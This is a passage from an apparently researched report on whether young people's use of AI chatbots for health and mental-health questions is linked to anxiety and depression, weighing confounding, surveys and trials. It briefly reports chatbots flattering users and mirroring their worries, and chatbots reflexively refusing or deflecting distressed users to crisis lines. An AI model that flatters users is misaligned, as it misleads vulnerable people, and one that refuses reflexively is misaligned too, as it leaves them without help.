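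Even that claim may be too strong for students. *Mapping generative AI use in the human brain* (2026) found no significant correlation between how often people used chatbots overall and their mental health. Using them for social and emotional purposes did correlate with depression, at 0.19. But the reported p-values imply a sample of only about 210 people, and a study that small would usually miss a correlation of 0.1, roughly the size of the Florida link.

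Studies that measure dependence on AI tend to find more of a link with anxiety and depression. *Anxiety and Depression Associated With the Dependent Use of Generative AI* (Chavez Sosa and Huancahuire-Vega, 2026) reports that association among 187 medical students in Peru. But dependence is not the same as frequent use, and distress could easily make a frequent user dependent.

Heavy internet use in general could also inflate the link, if heavy users are both more distressed and quicker to try a chatbot. The 2024–25 Healthy Minds data can't be used to test this, because no student answered both the AI questions and the question about daily time online. The survey includes the time question for half of its respondents, but omits it at colleges that choose the AI module.

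Loneliness is common enough to matter. In 2023–24, 27% of students told the Healthy Minds Network that they often felt isolated from others. Loneliness is clearly associated with depression, but it's less clear that lonely people ask AI more questions. Ueda and colleagues found that people without a close friend to confide in were, if anything, slightly less likely to use AI for support. Depression can also cause loneliness, because depressed people often withdraw from their friends. If it does, adjusting for loneliness could remove part of a real link.

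Field of study could make the link look stronger or weaker than it is. According to *Use of AI for Health Purposes and Its Association with Anxiety*, students in health, science and technology used AI for health more than those in the humanities and arts. If arts students are more distressed, the link would look weaker than it is, and adjusting for field of study would raise the odds ratio. Some health students may also count coursework as using AI for health. A nursing student who asks ChatGPT about the symptoms of pneumonia before an exam isn't asking out of personal worry, and including such students would shrink the difference between the groups.

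Access to care could also make the link look stronger or weaker. Someone who can't afford a therapist may stay distressed for longer and turn to a chatbot instead. But people with higher incomes use chatbots for health more, and if they are also less distressed, that would hide part of the link. The University of Nevada, Reno's *University study examines AI use in health questions* (2026) reports that people mainly use AI for health education, reassurance and guidance before they seek professional care, which sounds more like a first step than a substitute for a doctor.

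Access is also hard to measure. Only a random half of students taking the 2024–25 Healthy Minds survey receive questions about their insurance. In 2023–24, 29% of students with a health plan had no idea whether it would cover a visit to a local mental health provider, so having insurance is weak evidence that a student can get help.

### How sex could hide part of the link

A confounder hides a link when it makes people more likely to be distressed but less likely to ask AI, or the reverse. Sex is probably one such confounder, because women tend to be more anxious than men, but the women in the preprint on college students used AI for health less than the men did.

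A small imbalance between the sexes is enough to explain why the reported odds ratio for anxiety is 1.52 when the percentages give only 1.44. Suppose that among people who don't ask AI, 50% of women and 34% of men screen positive for anxiety, and that asking goes with 1.52 times the odds in both sexes. About 60% of the women and 44% of the men who ask would then screen positive. Now suppose women make up 57% of those who don't ask and 50% of those who do:

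| | Share of women | Women positive | Men positive | All positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked AI about health | 50% | 60% | 44% | 52% |
| Did not ask | 57% | 50% | 34% | 43% |

The overall rates match the Florida figures and give an odds ratio of 1.44. Comparing women with women and men with men gives 1.52. If both groups were 57% women, the overall odds ratio would be about 1.50, so most of the difference between 1.44 and 1.52 in this example comes from the groups having different shares of women.

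The rates for men and women are invented, so the example shows only that the explanation is possible. The explanation also fits the depression results. The reported odds ratio for depression is 1.46, almost the same as the 1.45 calculated from the percentages. Adjusting for sex would have changed this figure less than the one for anxiety if men and women differ less in depression than in anxiety.

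Adjusting for some factors would make the link larger, although people often assume that each further adjustment would shrink it. A list of unmeasured confounders is therefore evidence against a real effect only if there is reason to think that most of them inflate the link.

### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that a single unmeasured factor can overturn an association, but that a larger association takes a stronger factor. In 2017 VanderWeele and Ding turned this idea into a number called the E-value, the smallest strength at which an unmeasured factor could explain a result away if it were equally strongly related to both of the variables being linked.

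For the Florida study, two ratios describe a hidden factor's strength. Let $a$ be how many times as common the factor is among people who ask AI as among people who don't, and $b$ how many times as likely people with the factor are to screen positive. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) gives the most that such a factor can inflate the ratio of probabilities:

$$\frac{a \times b}{a + b - 1}$$

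To explain everything, this must be at least as large as the observed ratio of probabilities, $RR$. Setting $a$ and $b$ equal and solving for them gives the E-value:

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR \times (RR - 1)}$$

The formula needs a ratio of probabilities, but the university reports odds ratios. When the outcome is common, a standard approximation is to take the square root of the odds ratio. For anxiety, the square root of 1.52 is 1.233, and the E-value is

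$$1.233 + \sqrt{1.233 \times 0.233} \approx 1.77$$

For depression, the square root of 1.46 is 1.208, which gives an E-value of 1.71. The ratios from the published percentages, 1.21 for anxiety and 1.24 for depression, give almost the same range, with E-values of 1.71 and 1.78.

These E-values are low. *Inverse Confounding Analysis* (2026) discusses formula-fed babies, who were 3.9 times as likely as breastfed babies to die of respiratory disease. That link has an E-value of about 7.3. Very few hidden factors are that strong, but a factor with a strength of 1.77 is much easier to imagine.

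But a factor of that strength could explain the whole Florida link only under extreme conditions. The formula gives the largest effect the factor could have, which requires that everyone who asks AI has it, along with 57% of those who don't ask. If instead 20% of those who don't ask have the factor, and both ratios are still 1.77, then 35% of those who ask would have it, and it would inflate the ratio of probabilities by only about 10%. To explain the whole link with anxiety, 55% of those who ask would need to have it.

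It is also hard for any factor to make people 1.77 times as likely to screen positive, because so many already do. Taken together, the Healthy Minds figures on medication use and positive screens for anxiety or depression imply that about 65% of students who had taken psychiatric medication in the past year screened positive, compared with 39% of those who hadn't, a ratio of 1.68. If a factor so closely tied to mental illness falls short of 1.77, asthma or a long commute is unlikely to reach it.

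No single factor is likely to explain the whole link, except perhaps one that is itself a form of earlier distress. Several factors together could explain it more easily. Three unrelated factors that each inflated the ratio by 7% would together inflate it by about 23%, which is the size of the link with anxiety. But illness, disability and poor access to care overlap, so together they would explain less than the sum of their separate effects, and sex lowers the ratio instead of inflating it.

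The E-value doesn't measure how likely it is that confounding explains the result. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) treats the E-value as a threshold and proposes giving the strength of confounding a probability distribution instead. That would produce a probability that confounding explains the result, but the probability would depend on the researcher's assumptions about unmeasured confounders.

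Measurement error could explain the link more easily than confounding could. According to *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (2018), an error that differs between the groups needs to be only as large as the observed ratio to account for it. If people who ask AI were 1.23 times as likely to score above the cut-off as equally anxious people who don't, that alone would produce the link.

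Physical illness could cause such an error for depression, because its symptoms overlap with those on the PHQ-9. But the GAD-7 questions are almost entirely about worry, tension and irritability, and the gap in anxiety was just as large. Physical symptoms that look like depression therefore can't explain both results.

### What the survey asked, and when

The wording of the study's question about AI use could create part of the link without any third factor. If "health" included mental health, the study would have counted some people as users because they had asked AI about their anxiety or depression.

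The 2024–25 Healthy Minds questionnaire avoids this problem because it has separate items for physical and mental health, although respondents could still count a racing heart caused by anxiety as "identifying physical symptoms of sickness". The 2023–24 version may have been different, and the university's phrase "health-related questions" fits either kind of item.

The order of the survey questions may also make the link look stronger than it is. In 2024–25, students completed the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, then answered questions about diagnoses, therapy and medication before reaching the AI module. Someone who has just described their anxiety may find it easier to remember asking ChatGPT about it. People with no symptoms get no such reminder, so they may forget more of the health questions they asked it. The effect is probably small, since most people can remember whether they have ever used AI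 for their health.

Colleges can choose elective modules, such as the one on AI, and can also add custom questions. According to the Healthy Minds Network's design for 2023–24, colleges often used custom questions to borrow items from an elective module without running all of it. The data on AI could therefore come from an unusual mix of colleges, and the wording could differ at some of them.

That mix can itself produce a link. Suppose two colleges each have 1,000 students, and neither has a link between asking AI about health and anxiety. At the first, 30% of students ask and 50% are anxious, while at the second 10% ask and 40% are anxious. When the colleges are combined, 47.5% of those who ask are anxious, compared with 44% of those who don't, an odds ratio of 1.13. So even a threefold difference in AI use between colleges would explain only a small part of the Florida link. Researchers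 can remove this confounding by comparing students within each college.

The problem is greatest when only a few colleges take part. Fordham University reports that the 675 students in the study by Liu and colleagues came from an art and design school and a large public university. Students at two such different schools could easily differ in both distress and AI use.

### Who answered the survey

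If the Florida data came from Healthy Minds, the low response rate could have distorted the odds ratio, depending on how the response rates of four groups compare: anxious and non-anxious students who ask AI, and anxious and non-anxious students who don't. The survey multiplies the size of each group by its response rate, so

$$\text{observed odds ratio} = \text{true odds ratio} \times \frac{r_{\text{anxious, ask}} \times r_{\text{not anxious, don't ask}}}{r_{\text{anxious, don't ask}} \times r_{\text{not anxious, ask}}}$$

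where each $r$ is a response rate. The table shows how much four patterns would distort the result.

| Pattern | Anxious, ask | Anxious, don't ask | Not anxious, ask | Not anxious, don't ask | Odds ratio multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety doubles the response rate | 12% | 12% | 6% | 6% | 1 |
| Anxiety doubles it and asking AI raises it by half | 18% | 12% | 9% | 6% | 1 |
| Anxiety adds 4 points and asking AI adds 3 | 13% | 10% | 9% | 6% | 0.87 |
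| Only anxious students who ask AI respond more | 13% | 9% | 9% | 9% | 1.44 |

In the first two patterns, the survey would greatly overstate how common anxiety is but still give the correct odds ratio. In the third, it would understate the link. Non-response creates a false link only when the combination of being anxious and asking AI raises the response rate by more than the product of their separate effects.

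That could happen if people who deal with worry by looking for answers are especially keen to take a mental health survey. The Healthy Minds survey ends with information about where to get help, which might appeal to them. But students would have to know this in advance, and nobody seems to have tested whether those who deal with worry this way respond more.

A high response rate would limit this bias. If 90% of each of three groups responded, the fourth group's response rate couldn't exceed 100%, so the survey could multiply the odds ratio by at most 1.11. A 9% response rate sets no practical limit, and the network's weights don't correct for this kind of bias.

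## The view that asking AI can help, and under what conditions

People who take painkillers are in more pain than people who don't, but the pills didn't cause the pain. The Florida link could work the same way. Suppose 55% of the young adults who asked AI about health would have screened positive for anxiety without asking, and that asking lowered this to 52%. Among those who didn't ask, 43% screened positive. The study would have found the same nine-point gap, even though AI had helped.

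So the link by itself doesn't count against the view that AI helps. Direct evidence for that view is harder to find, and nearly all of it concerns AI mental health support, which is a narrower use than asking the kinds of health questions in the Florida study.

### People who would otherwise ask no one

For someone who would otherwise ask no one, a chatbot is useful if it is better than no help, even if it is worse than a doctor or therapist. McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, note that 18% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode in the past year, and that 40% of those received no mental health care. Their co-author Hao Yu of Harvard Medical School argues for AI in Harvard Gazette's *AI use surging for mental health help among young people*, on the grounds that the US has too few child psychiatrists,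 while a chatbot is patient and needs no appointment. The Jed Foundation reports that 65% of young people who turned to AI did so because they had no one they trusted to confide in.

A chatbot may also make it easier to seek care. A student who fears that her racing heart means heart disease can ask about it at 2 a.m. without feeling foolish. If the answer explains that panic attacks can feel like this, and that a doctor can check her heart and treat the panic, she has a possible explanation and knows whom to see. Someone who has ignored a changing mole for months might book an appointment because a chatbot told him to.

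This is a good argument for people who would otherwise ask no one, but that group may be small. Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026), in *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*, analyzed a survey of 24,132 students in England. Of the 662 who had used a general-purpose chatbot for mental health support in the past year, 52 (8%) had no other source of support.

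The Jed Foundation's 65% and the English 8% measure different things. A pupil who spoke to a teacher in March may have no one she trusts in November, but the English survey would still count her as having had other support. The survey also didn't record whether pupils used AI or other support first, so AI may have led some of the 610 to the other support.

If young people used AI mainly because they couldn't find a clinician, use should be higher in rural areas, where clinicians are scarcer. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), a later survey, found no significant difference. Yu takes this as a hopeful sign that AI could soften the effects of the rural shortage. But only 22 of the AI users in that survey lived outside a metropolitan area, far too few to tell whether rural use differs.

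### How use has grown, and who knows about it

The research organization RAND led both of these US surveys. The surveys drew on panels that recruit households by random sampling, so they should represent young people better than surveys of volunteers from commercial panels. About half of those invited answered the first survey, and 58% answered the second.

| | February–March 2025 | November 2025 |
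|---|---|---|
| Respondents aged 12 to 21 | 1,058 | 1,009 |
| Had used AI for mental health advice | 13.1% | 19.2% |
| Same, aged 18 to 21 | 22.2% | 24.1% |
| Same, aged 12 to 17 (calculated) | about 8% | about 16% |
| Users who asked at least monthly | 65.5% | 42.8% |
| Share of all respondents who asked at least monthly (calculated) | 8.6% | 8.2% |
| Users who found the advice somewhat or very helpful | 92.7% | 91.7% |

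RAND describes the increase as more than 40% in a year, although the surveys were about nine months apart. The Harvard Gazette's figure of 60% seems to come from comparing the rounded fractions "one in eight" and "one in five". The exact percentages give an increase of 47%.

The growth was almost entirely in occasional use, since the share of all young people who asked at least once a month didn't rise. Part of the growth may also come from a change in the question's wording. The first survey asked about advice when feeling sad, angry or nervous, and the second added "stressed", which most students feel at some point in a term. Among those aged 18 to 21, the group closest to the Florida sample, use rose by only two points, which could easily be due to chance because the first survey had just 147 respondents of that age.

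Estimates for other groups vary widely. In the English student survey, only 2.7% had used AI for mental health support in the past year, while the Youth Endowment Fund's *One in four teens turn to AI chatbots for mental health support* gives 25% for 13- to 17-year-olds in England and Wales. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) cites a review in which published figures ranged from 3% to 70% of AI users, a spread the review attributed to inconsistent definitions. The English students came mainly from Oxfordshire and Liverpool, and nearly 8,000 others stopped before reaching the questions on support, but neither fact seems enough to explain a ninefold difference.

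In the November survey, 63% of users had told no one that they asked AI for mental health advice. About 28% had told a friend and 16% a trusted adult, such as a parent, teacher or doctor. Users who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were no more likely than others to have told anyone about using AI, though the estimate is imprecise.

Some of them may have asked only because they could do so privately. That privacy also means nobody else can correct bad advice or notice when a first step has become a habit. It isn't clear that 63% is unusual, however. Most people probably don't tell anyone about their web searches either, and McBain and colleagues know of no comparable figures on how often young people tell their parents about seeing a therapist.

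### Why high ratings are weak evidence of benefit

Nine in ten users in the November survey called the advice helpful, but this does not establish that it helps. Only 25% called it "very helpful", while 67% chose "somewhat helpful". The only other option was "not helpful", so users who felt much the same after the advice had no neutral answer to choose.

The English survey offered a middle option. Of the students who rated their experience, 56% found AI helpful, 13% found it unhelpful and 31% said neither. The lack of a middle option in the other survey probably explains much of the gap between 92% and 56%, though the English students' younger age may also have mattered. Two other polls put the share who found AI helpful at 66% (Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*) and 69% (Education Week's *Artificial Intelligence Data*, 2026). The Jed Foundation,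 by contrast, concludes that young people are not finding AI helpful for mental health, and says many of them knew it was telling them what they wanted to hear.

McBain and colleagues doubt their own 92% figure because of flattery. People like advice that agrees with them, whether or not it is good. Timing is also a problem, because people ask for advice when they feel worst. Most bad moods lift within days whatever anyone does, so even useless advice will often come just before an improvement. Someone caught in the cycle of repeated asking that Zhai describes could also sincerely rate every answer as helpful.

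*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health*, a guide for primary care providers (Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues, 2026), describes a patient whose opinion of her chatbot changed over time. Ms A, a 27-year-old paralegal with an anxiety disorder, scored 16 on the GAD-7 around the time she began confiding in a chatbot. Six months later she scored 8, and she credited the chatbot with helping her rethink negative thoughts. By nine months her score had risen to 18. She had noticed that the chatbot mostly mirrored her own language, which sometimes amplified her worries, and she felt more cut off from her peers. Her work had also become more stressful, so the chatbot may not have caused the relapse. It may not have caused the earlier improvement either. But in a survey at six months, she would have counted as a satisfied user.

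Some users also report serious harm. In the Mental Health UK poll, 20% of those who had used chatbots for mental health support said this had helped them avoid a possible crisis, and 11% said it had triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis. Both figures are self-reported, so a reader who accepts the first should take the second as seriously.

Finally, 63% of the English students who used AI wanted more support than they had received, which suggests that even when AI helped, it often fell well short of what they needed. The figure doesn't show that AI failed them, because students with serious problems are more likely both to try everything available and to need more. Okechukwu and colleagues found that AI use and unmet need were both concentrated among minority and more vulnerable students.

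### Trials of purpose-built chatbots

A randomized trial avoids most of these problems, because it compares people who got a chatbot with similar people who didn't. Most of the relevant trials have tested chatbots built to deliver techniques from psychological treatment.

The best-known study is a trial by Heinz and colleagues of Therabot, a generative chatbot. They randomly assigned 106 people to use it for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list. In their guide, Nadkarni and colleagues report that symptoms of depression and generalized anxiety fell more in the Therabot group. People in that group rated their relationship with the chatbot as comparable to one with a human therapist. The guide doesn't give the size of the difference in symptoms.

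A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, since people on it get no attention and know they are missing out. It can't show whether Therabot is as good as a therapist, but it is close to the right comparison for someone who would otherwise get no help.

In *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues pooled 14 randomized trials with 6,314 participants. In each trial, the comparison group had no chatbot. On average, the chatbots reduced problems such as depression and anxiety by 0.30 standard deviations, which is a small effect. If GAD-7 anxiety scores in a trial have a standard deviation of 4 points, that reduction is a little over one point on a scale that runs to 21. The 95% confidence interval, 0.004 to 0.59, only just excludes zero.

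The effects also varied widely around the average. Zhang and colleagues give a 95% prediction interval of −0.85 to 1.67, the range in which the true effect of a new, similar trial would probably fall. (The interval would normally be centered on 0.30 but isn't, so one end may be a misprint.) An interval that wide implies that between a quarter and a third of such chatbots would have no benefit or make people worse. Chatbots that mainly offered social interaction did better than those that helped with specific tasks, which isn't encouraging for AI health questions, because answering one is closer to a task.

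A Chinese trial, *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (2026), compared a chatbot with both human help and no help. It enrolled 90 people aged 18 to 27, nearly all of them students, who had at least mild anxiety. Thirty had two one-hour text sessions a week for four weeks with a chatbot running on GPT-3.5, which the researchers instructed to use cognitive behavioral therapy. Another 30 had the same number of sessions with psychology and psychiatry undergraduates, who had trained for three months and pretended to be an AI. The last 30 received no treatment. Because both treated groups believed they were talking to a machine, their attitudes to AI can't explain any difference between the two groups.

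Average GAD-7 scores fell by 1.94 points with the chatbot and 3.57 with the student counselors. Patients usually notice a change of about 3 or 4 points. In the main analysis, neither group ended up significantly less anxious than the untreated group. In an analysis that excluded three dropouts, the group with student counselors did significantly better than the untreated group. The chatbot group improved only during the first two weeks.

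The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. With 30 people in each group, it would detect an effect of 0.30 standard deviations only about one time in five, so it doesn't contradict the pooled result. It also illustrates the problem with ratings. The chatbot group's anxiety fell significantly during the trial, and its members could truthfully have said they felt better, but the comparison with untreated people didn't show that the chatbot was responsible.

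Any benefit may also be short-lived. Nadkarni and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 18 chatbot trials with 3,477 participants, which found small improvements in depression (0.26 standard deviations) and anxiety (0.19) that had disappeared three months later. These results may not apply to current generative AI, because many earlier chatbots chose from prewritten replies. The guide counts a 2017 trial of Woebot as a trial of generative AI, but the American Psychological Association lists Woebot as rules-based. Even GPT-3.5 was far less capable than the models people use in 2026, which might do better.

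### From treatment to health questions

The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) states that the studies suggesting a benefit don't include general-purpose chatbots. However, chatbots designed for treatment can use much the same underlying technology. The chatbot in the Chinese trial ran on Microsoft's general-purpose Copilot, and a set of instructions, a timetable and supervision turned it into a treatment.

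Those additions matter a great deal for worry about health because they gave participants two protections that ChatGPT users don't have. Participants could use the chatbot only during their sessions, so they couldn't ask it about the same symptom five times in one night. The researchers also monitored every conversation and stepped in if one looked risky.

Cognitive behavioral therapy teaches people to question alarming thoughts and tolerate some doubt, whereas a general-purpose chatbot asked about a twitching eyelid will usually just answer the question. The two could have opposite effects on a person with health anxiety, because treatment aims to reduce how often the person seeks reassurance, and a reassuring answer reinforces the habit.

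The trials also enrolled people who were already anxious or depressed and wanted help. Many people who ask AI about a rash aren't anxious and only want to know what it is. For them, a good outcome is understanding the problem and doing something sensible about it, which GAD-7 scores after four weeks don't measure.

A pilot trial that Nadkarni and colleagues describe comes closest to the situation in the Florida study. Researchers randomly assigned 124 people to take their questions to either a generative chatbot or a nurse hotline, and anxiety and depression improved about equally in both groups. This is promising because a worried person might otherwise call a nurse hotline. But 21 of the 124 didn't complete the questionnaires, and the trial had no group that asked nobody, so it can't show that either service caused the improvement.

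### Whether AI leads people to professional care or replaces it

Young people who use AI for mental health advice see professionals at least as often as others. In the November survey, those who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the past six months had 1.89 times the odds of having used AI this way. Nearly half of the English students who used AI had also used formal health or social care services. Allem and colleagues found no significant link in either direction. In the preprint on college students, more anxious AI users were more likely to get professional help.

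None of this shows that AI led anyone to see a doctor, because people in distress turn to both. Education Week reports that 59% of young people who used AI for mental health said it had encouraged them to seek professional help or crisis services. That is better evidence, but it doesn't show how many sought that help. Chatbots often recommend professional help as a precaution, and users can easily ignore a standard warning.

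Ueda and colleagues asked most directly whether AI was replacing visits to mental health professionals. Among AI users who were currently seeing a professional, 26% said they went more often than before they started using AI for support, and 16% said they went less often. Among those who had seen one only in the past, 9% said they went more often and 35% said they went less often.

Former patients were bound to report more of a decline than current ones, because anyone who stopped going is by definition a former patient. The difference therefore doesn't show that AI adds to care for current patients and replaces it for former ones. Therapy also normally comes to an end, so some of the 35% would have stopped anyway. The survey can't show how many because only people who used AI were asked this question.

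Using AI in place of professional care would do the most harm to people who are still unwell, but they were no more likely than other AI users to have cut back on that care. Among AI users with moderate to severe symptoms, 26% saw professionals less often, compared with 30% of those without such symptoms. The main concern is the heaviest users, about half of whom saw professionals less often.

AI could also delay care instead of replacing it. Ms A wanted a therapist when she began using her chatbot but hadn't found one she could work with. She started looking seriously nine months later, after her relapse. A survey question about whether people see their therapist less often would miss this delay, because she didn't have a therapist.

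Hopelab cites a report in which nearly half of the teenagers who used AI for emotional support said they turned to it more often than to people. Those teenagers may still talk to friends as much as before, because asking a chatbot takes only a minute and they can do it ten times a day. Taken together, the surveys fit better with AI adding to human help than replacing it, at least for most users.

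Schleider and Morris (2026), in *Debate*, argue that companies should design general-purpose chatbots to connect users with proven forms of support. They say current chatbots too often respond to distress by refusing to talk or by referring the user to a crisis line, which may protect the company without meeting the young person's immediate need. They are equally wary of long, therapy-like conversations with untested chatbots.

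### What professionals advise, and which advice has evidence behind it

The best-supported advice is to avoid relying on a chatbot in a crisis. Nadkarni and colleagues describe a test of 29 chatbots with simulated conversations about suicide risk. None gave a fully adequate response, and 48% were inadequate even by a looser standard. They often failed to provide emergency contact information. In another study, therapy chatbots responded inappropriately or dangerously at least a fifth of the time to prompts that described suicidal thoughts, delusions, mania and similar problems. Newer models may do better, but people in danger shouldn't rely on that possibility.

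Zhai and Laura Shannonhouse, who both train therapists, discuss the same danger in *GenAI can contribute to suicidal desires*, a July 2026 article for the Tampa Bay Times. They call for rules and best practices to guide developers, clinicians and parents. They also argue that a lonely person may feel abandoned when a chatbot offers a link to a crisis line, and that AI use and social withdrawal may reinforce each other. They rely on a theory of suicide in which chronic loneliness is the first step toward self-harm. The survey evidence doesn't show social withdrawal among ordinary users, who turn to friends and family at least as much as other people do. Heavy users, who were more likely to have had suicidal thoughts, could still be withdrawing.

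The American Psychological Association tells clinicians to ask patients whether they use chatbots, and tells users to let their health providers know. The RAND-led survey supports this advice, since most young users had told nobody and those who talked to a physician were no more likely to have disclosed it. Nobody seems to have tested whether patients do better when a clinician asks.

The association and Nadkarni and colleagues both want people to use chatbots alongside professional care, not in place of it. The guide suggests using them to track symptoms and practice skills between therapy sessions. This caution is sensible, but it rests mainly on a lack of evidence. According to the guide, trials have compared generative chatbots with waiting lists, information or educational apps, but not with treatment by an expert clinician. The advice also offers little to people who have no clinician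 and would otherwise ask no one, for whom the case for AI is strongest.

The association also lists signs that someone relies on a chatbot too much, such as preferring it to people, hiding its use or spending excessive time with it. The findings on heavy users give some support to using time spent as a sign. Hiding is a less useful sign if it includes not mentioning the chatbot, because that would apply to nearly two-thirds of young users. Privacy advice doesn't need a trial to support it. Nadkarni and colleagues point out that the US health privacy law HIPAA doesn't cover consumer chatbots, so users have good reason to leave out identifying details.

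Hardly any of this guidance deals with ordinary questions about symptoms. The best fit for them is Zhai's test of whether an answer leads to a sensible next step or to the same question again. The test agrees with what clinicians know about reassurance seeking, and it is easy to try. But the people who need it most may find it hardest to follow, because asking one more question can feel like the sensible next step to someone frightened about a symptom.

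## What studies over time and experiments show about cause

Explanations of the Florida link differ on whether distress comes before or after AI health questions. Researchers can test this by surveying the same people again some months later, or by randomly assigning people to use a chatbot in different ways. Several teams have done one or the other for AI use in general, but hardly any have looked at health questions.

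### How repeated surveys separate the two directions

The simplest study of this kind measures distress and AI use twice in the same people. Leaving out the error terms, researchers then estimate two equations:

$$\text{distress}_2 = a \times \text{distress}_1 + b \times \text{AI use}_1$$

$$\text{AI use}_2 = c \times \text{AI use}_1 + d \times \text{distress}_1$$

This is called a cross-lagged panel model. The coefficient $b$ is positive if, among people who were equally distressed at the start, those who used AI more were more distressed later. The coefficient $d$ is positive if, among people who used AI equally at the start, those who were more distressed used it more later. If worry leads people to ask AI questions and asking makes them more worried, both coefficients would be positive.

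Both can also be positive when neither thing affects the other. For example, a student's chronic illness might make her anxious most of the time and also give her many questions for ChatGPT. If she takes the first survey after two good weeks, her GAD-7 score will be lower than usual. Her many questions are a sign that she is normally more anxious than that, so they predict her higher score at the next survey without having raised it.

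This problem can be large. Suppose that one lasting factor accounts for half the variation in anxiety and half the variation in asking, and that the rest is random from one survey to the next. Any two of the four measurements then have a correlation of 0.5, and

$$b = d = \frac{0.5 - 0.5^2}{1 - 0.5^2} = \frac{1}{3}$$

even though neither affects the other. Psychologists often count anything above 0.12 as a large effect in such models.

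Studies over time can avoid this problem by comparing people with themselves. Say Ana asks about ten health questions a week and usually scores 12 on the GAD-7, while Ben asks one and usually scores 4. Comparing the two links asking to anxiety. But if Ana also scores 12 after weeks when she asks only three questions, there is no sign that asking less would reduce her anxiety.

The random intercept cross-lagged panel model, discussed in Usami's *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations* (2022), makes this comparison for a whole sample. It estimates each person's usual level of both variables, then tests whether a rise above that level in one precedes a rise in the other. It needs at least three surveys, because two can't separate a person's usual level from a temporary change. *Hello Darkness, My Old Friend* applied the model to loneliness in adolescents. Those who were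 generally lonelier had more symptoms of anxiety and depression, and adolescents also tended to have more symptoms when they were lonelier than usual. Lasting differences between adolescents could fully explain the first result but not the second.

### What the follow-up studies found

*AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) is the Chinese study mentioned earlier. The researchers surveyed 3,843 adolescents, with an average age of 13, in the spring and autumn semesters of 2022. The adolescents completed the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7, answered five questions about dependence on AI, such as whether they had tried and failed to cut down, and said why they used it. The table gives standardized coefficients.

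| Spring | Autumn | Using depression | Using anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Dependence on AI | 0.104 | 0.078 |
| Dependence on AI | Distress | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Distress | Using AI to escape problems | 0.072 | 0.074 |
| Distress | Using AI to find information | −0.053 | −0.038 |

The p-values imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.01 to 0.05 for the effect of dependence on later distress, so the effect may be zero. With only two surveys, lasting differences between adolescents could have produced the coefficients of 0.104 and 0.078. Those differences would normally also raise the estimated effect of dependence on distress, so they are less likely to explain why that estimate is close to zero.

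The last row counts somewhat against the view that distress leads to health questions. Distressed adolescents became slightly less interested in using AI to find information, which includes asking about a symptom. But the researchers asked about information in general, and a depressed 13-year-old may lose interest in looking up history facts while still worrying about a headache. The surveys also largely predate ChatGPT, so the AI was mostly older technology such as voice assistants.

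A more recent study covers current chatbots. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* (Liu, Gu and Shi, 2026) followed 1,451 students at two Chinese universities. It measured their dependence on AI in January 2026 and their anxiety, with the GAD-7, in June. The dependence scale covers insecurity without AI and reliance on its feedback for reassurance, but for academic work rather than health.

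The direct coefficient from dependence on AI to later anxiety was −0.030, which chance could easily produce. This estimate controls for students' unwillingness to put up with unpleasant thoughts and feelings, measured in March. More dependent students were slightly more willing to put up with them, and adding this indirect path of −0.077 gives a total of about −0.11. So students who relied more on AI were, if anything, a little less anxious five months later. But the researchers didn't measure anxiety in January. Calmer students may simply have been more comfortable relying on AI, and the study can't test whether anxiety leads to dependence.

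The strongest follow-up evidence on adults comes from the team behind the US survey that linked daily AI use to depression. In *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026), Perlis, Gunning and colleagues analyzed survey data as if they came from a randomized trial. The treatment was frequent AI use, defined as several times a week or more, and the team adjusted for measured differences between frequent users and others. Of 19,099 adults surveyed at the start, 3,109 returned for a follow-up between June 2024 and January 2025. The change in PHQ-9 scores was 0.18 points lower among frequent users than among others, where lower scores mean fewer symptoms (confidence interval −0.94 to 0.59).

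In the single survey by Perlis and colleagues, once-a-day users scored 1.08 points worse than non-users. The follow-up makes it unlikely that frequent use led to a further worsening of that size. HMP Global Learning Network quotes the team as saying that confounding may explain the earlier findings, but reverse causation could explain them just as well.

There are two reasons for caution about this result. Only 16% of the original respondents came back, and the frequent users were already using AI when the study began. If AI had raised their scores in their first few weeks of use and then had no further effect, their scores would not have changed during the study. A study of people just starting to use AI would avoid the second problem.

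*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) comes closest of these studies to examining health questions. It followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months and separated asking questions and seeking advice from uses such as translation. At a single point in time, people who used ChatGPT for questions and advice were lonelier, which was in turn associated with lower well-being. Changes over the six months showed no such link. These results are consistent with lonely people asking more questions but not becoming lonelier as a result. However, the study doesn't separate health questions from other questions, and low well-being isn't the same as a positive screen for anxiety or depression.

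One study found evidence in both directions, but for more social uses of chatbots. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in four English-speaking countries every four months for a year. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people completed at least one survey and 979 completed all four. People who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more for company, conversation or advice on life decisions four months later, and greater use of this kind also preceded greater isolation.

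The second half of that result depends on the measure used. Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted later chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted feeling disconnected. They call their analyses exploratory.

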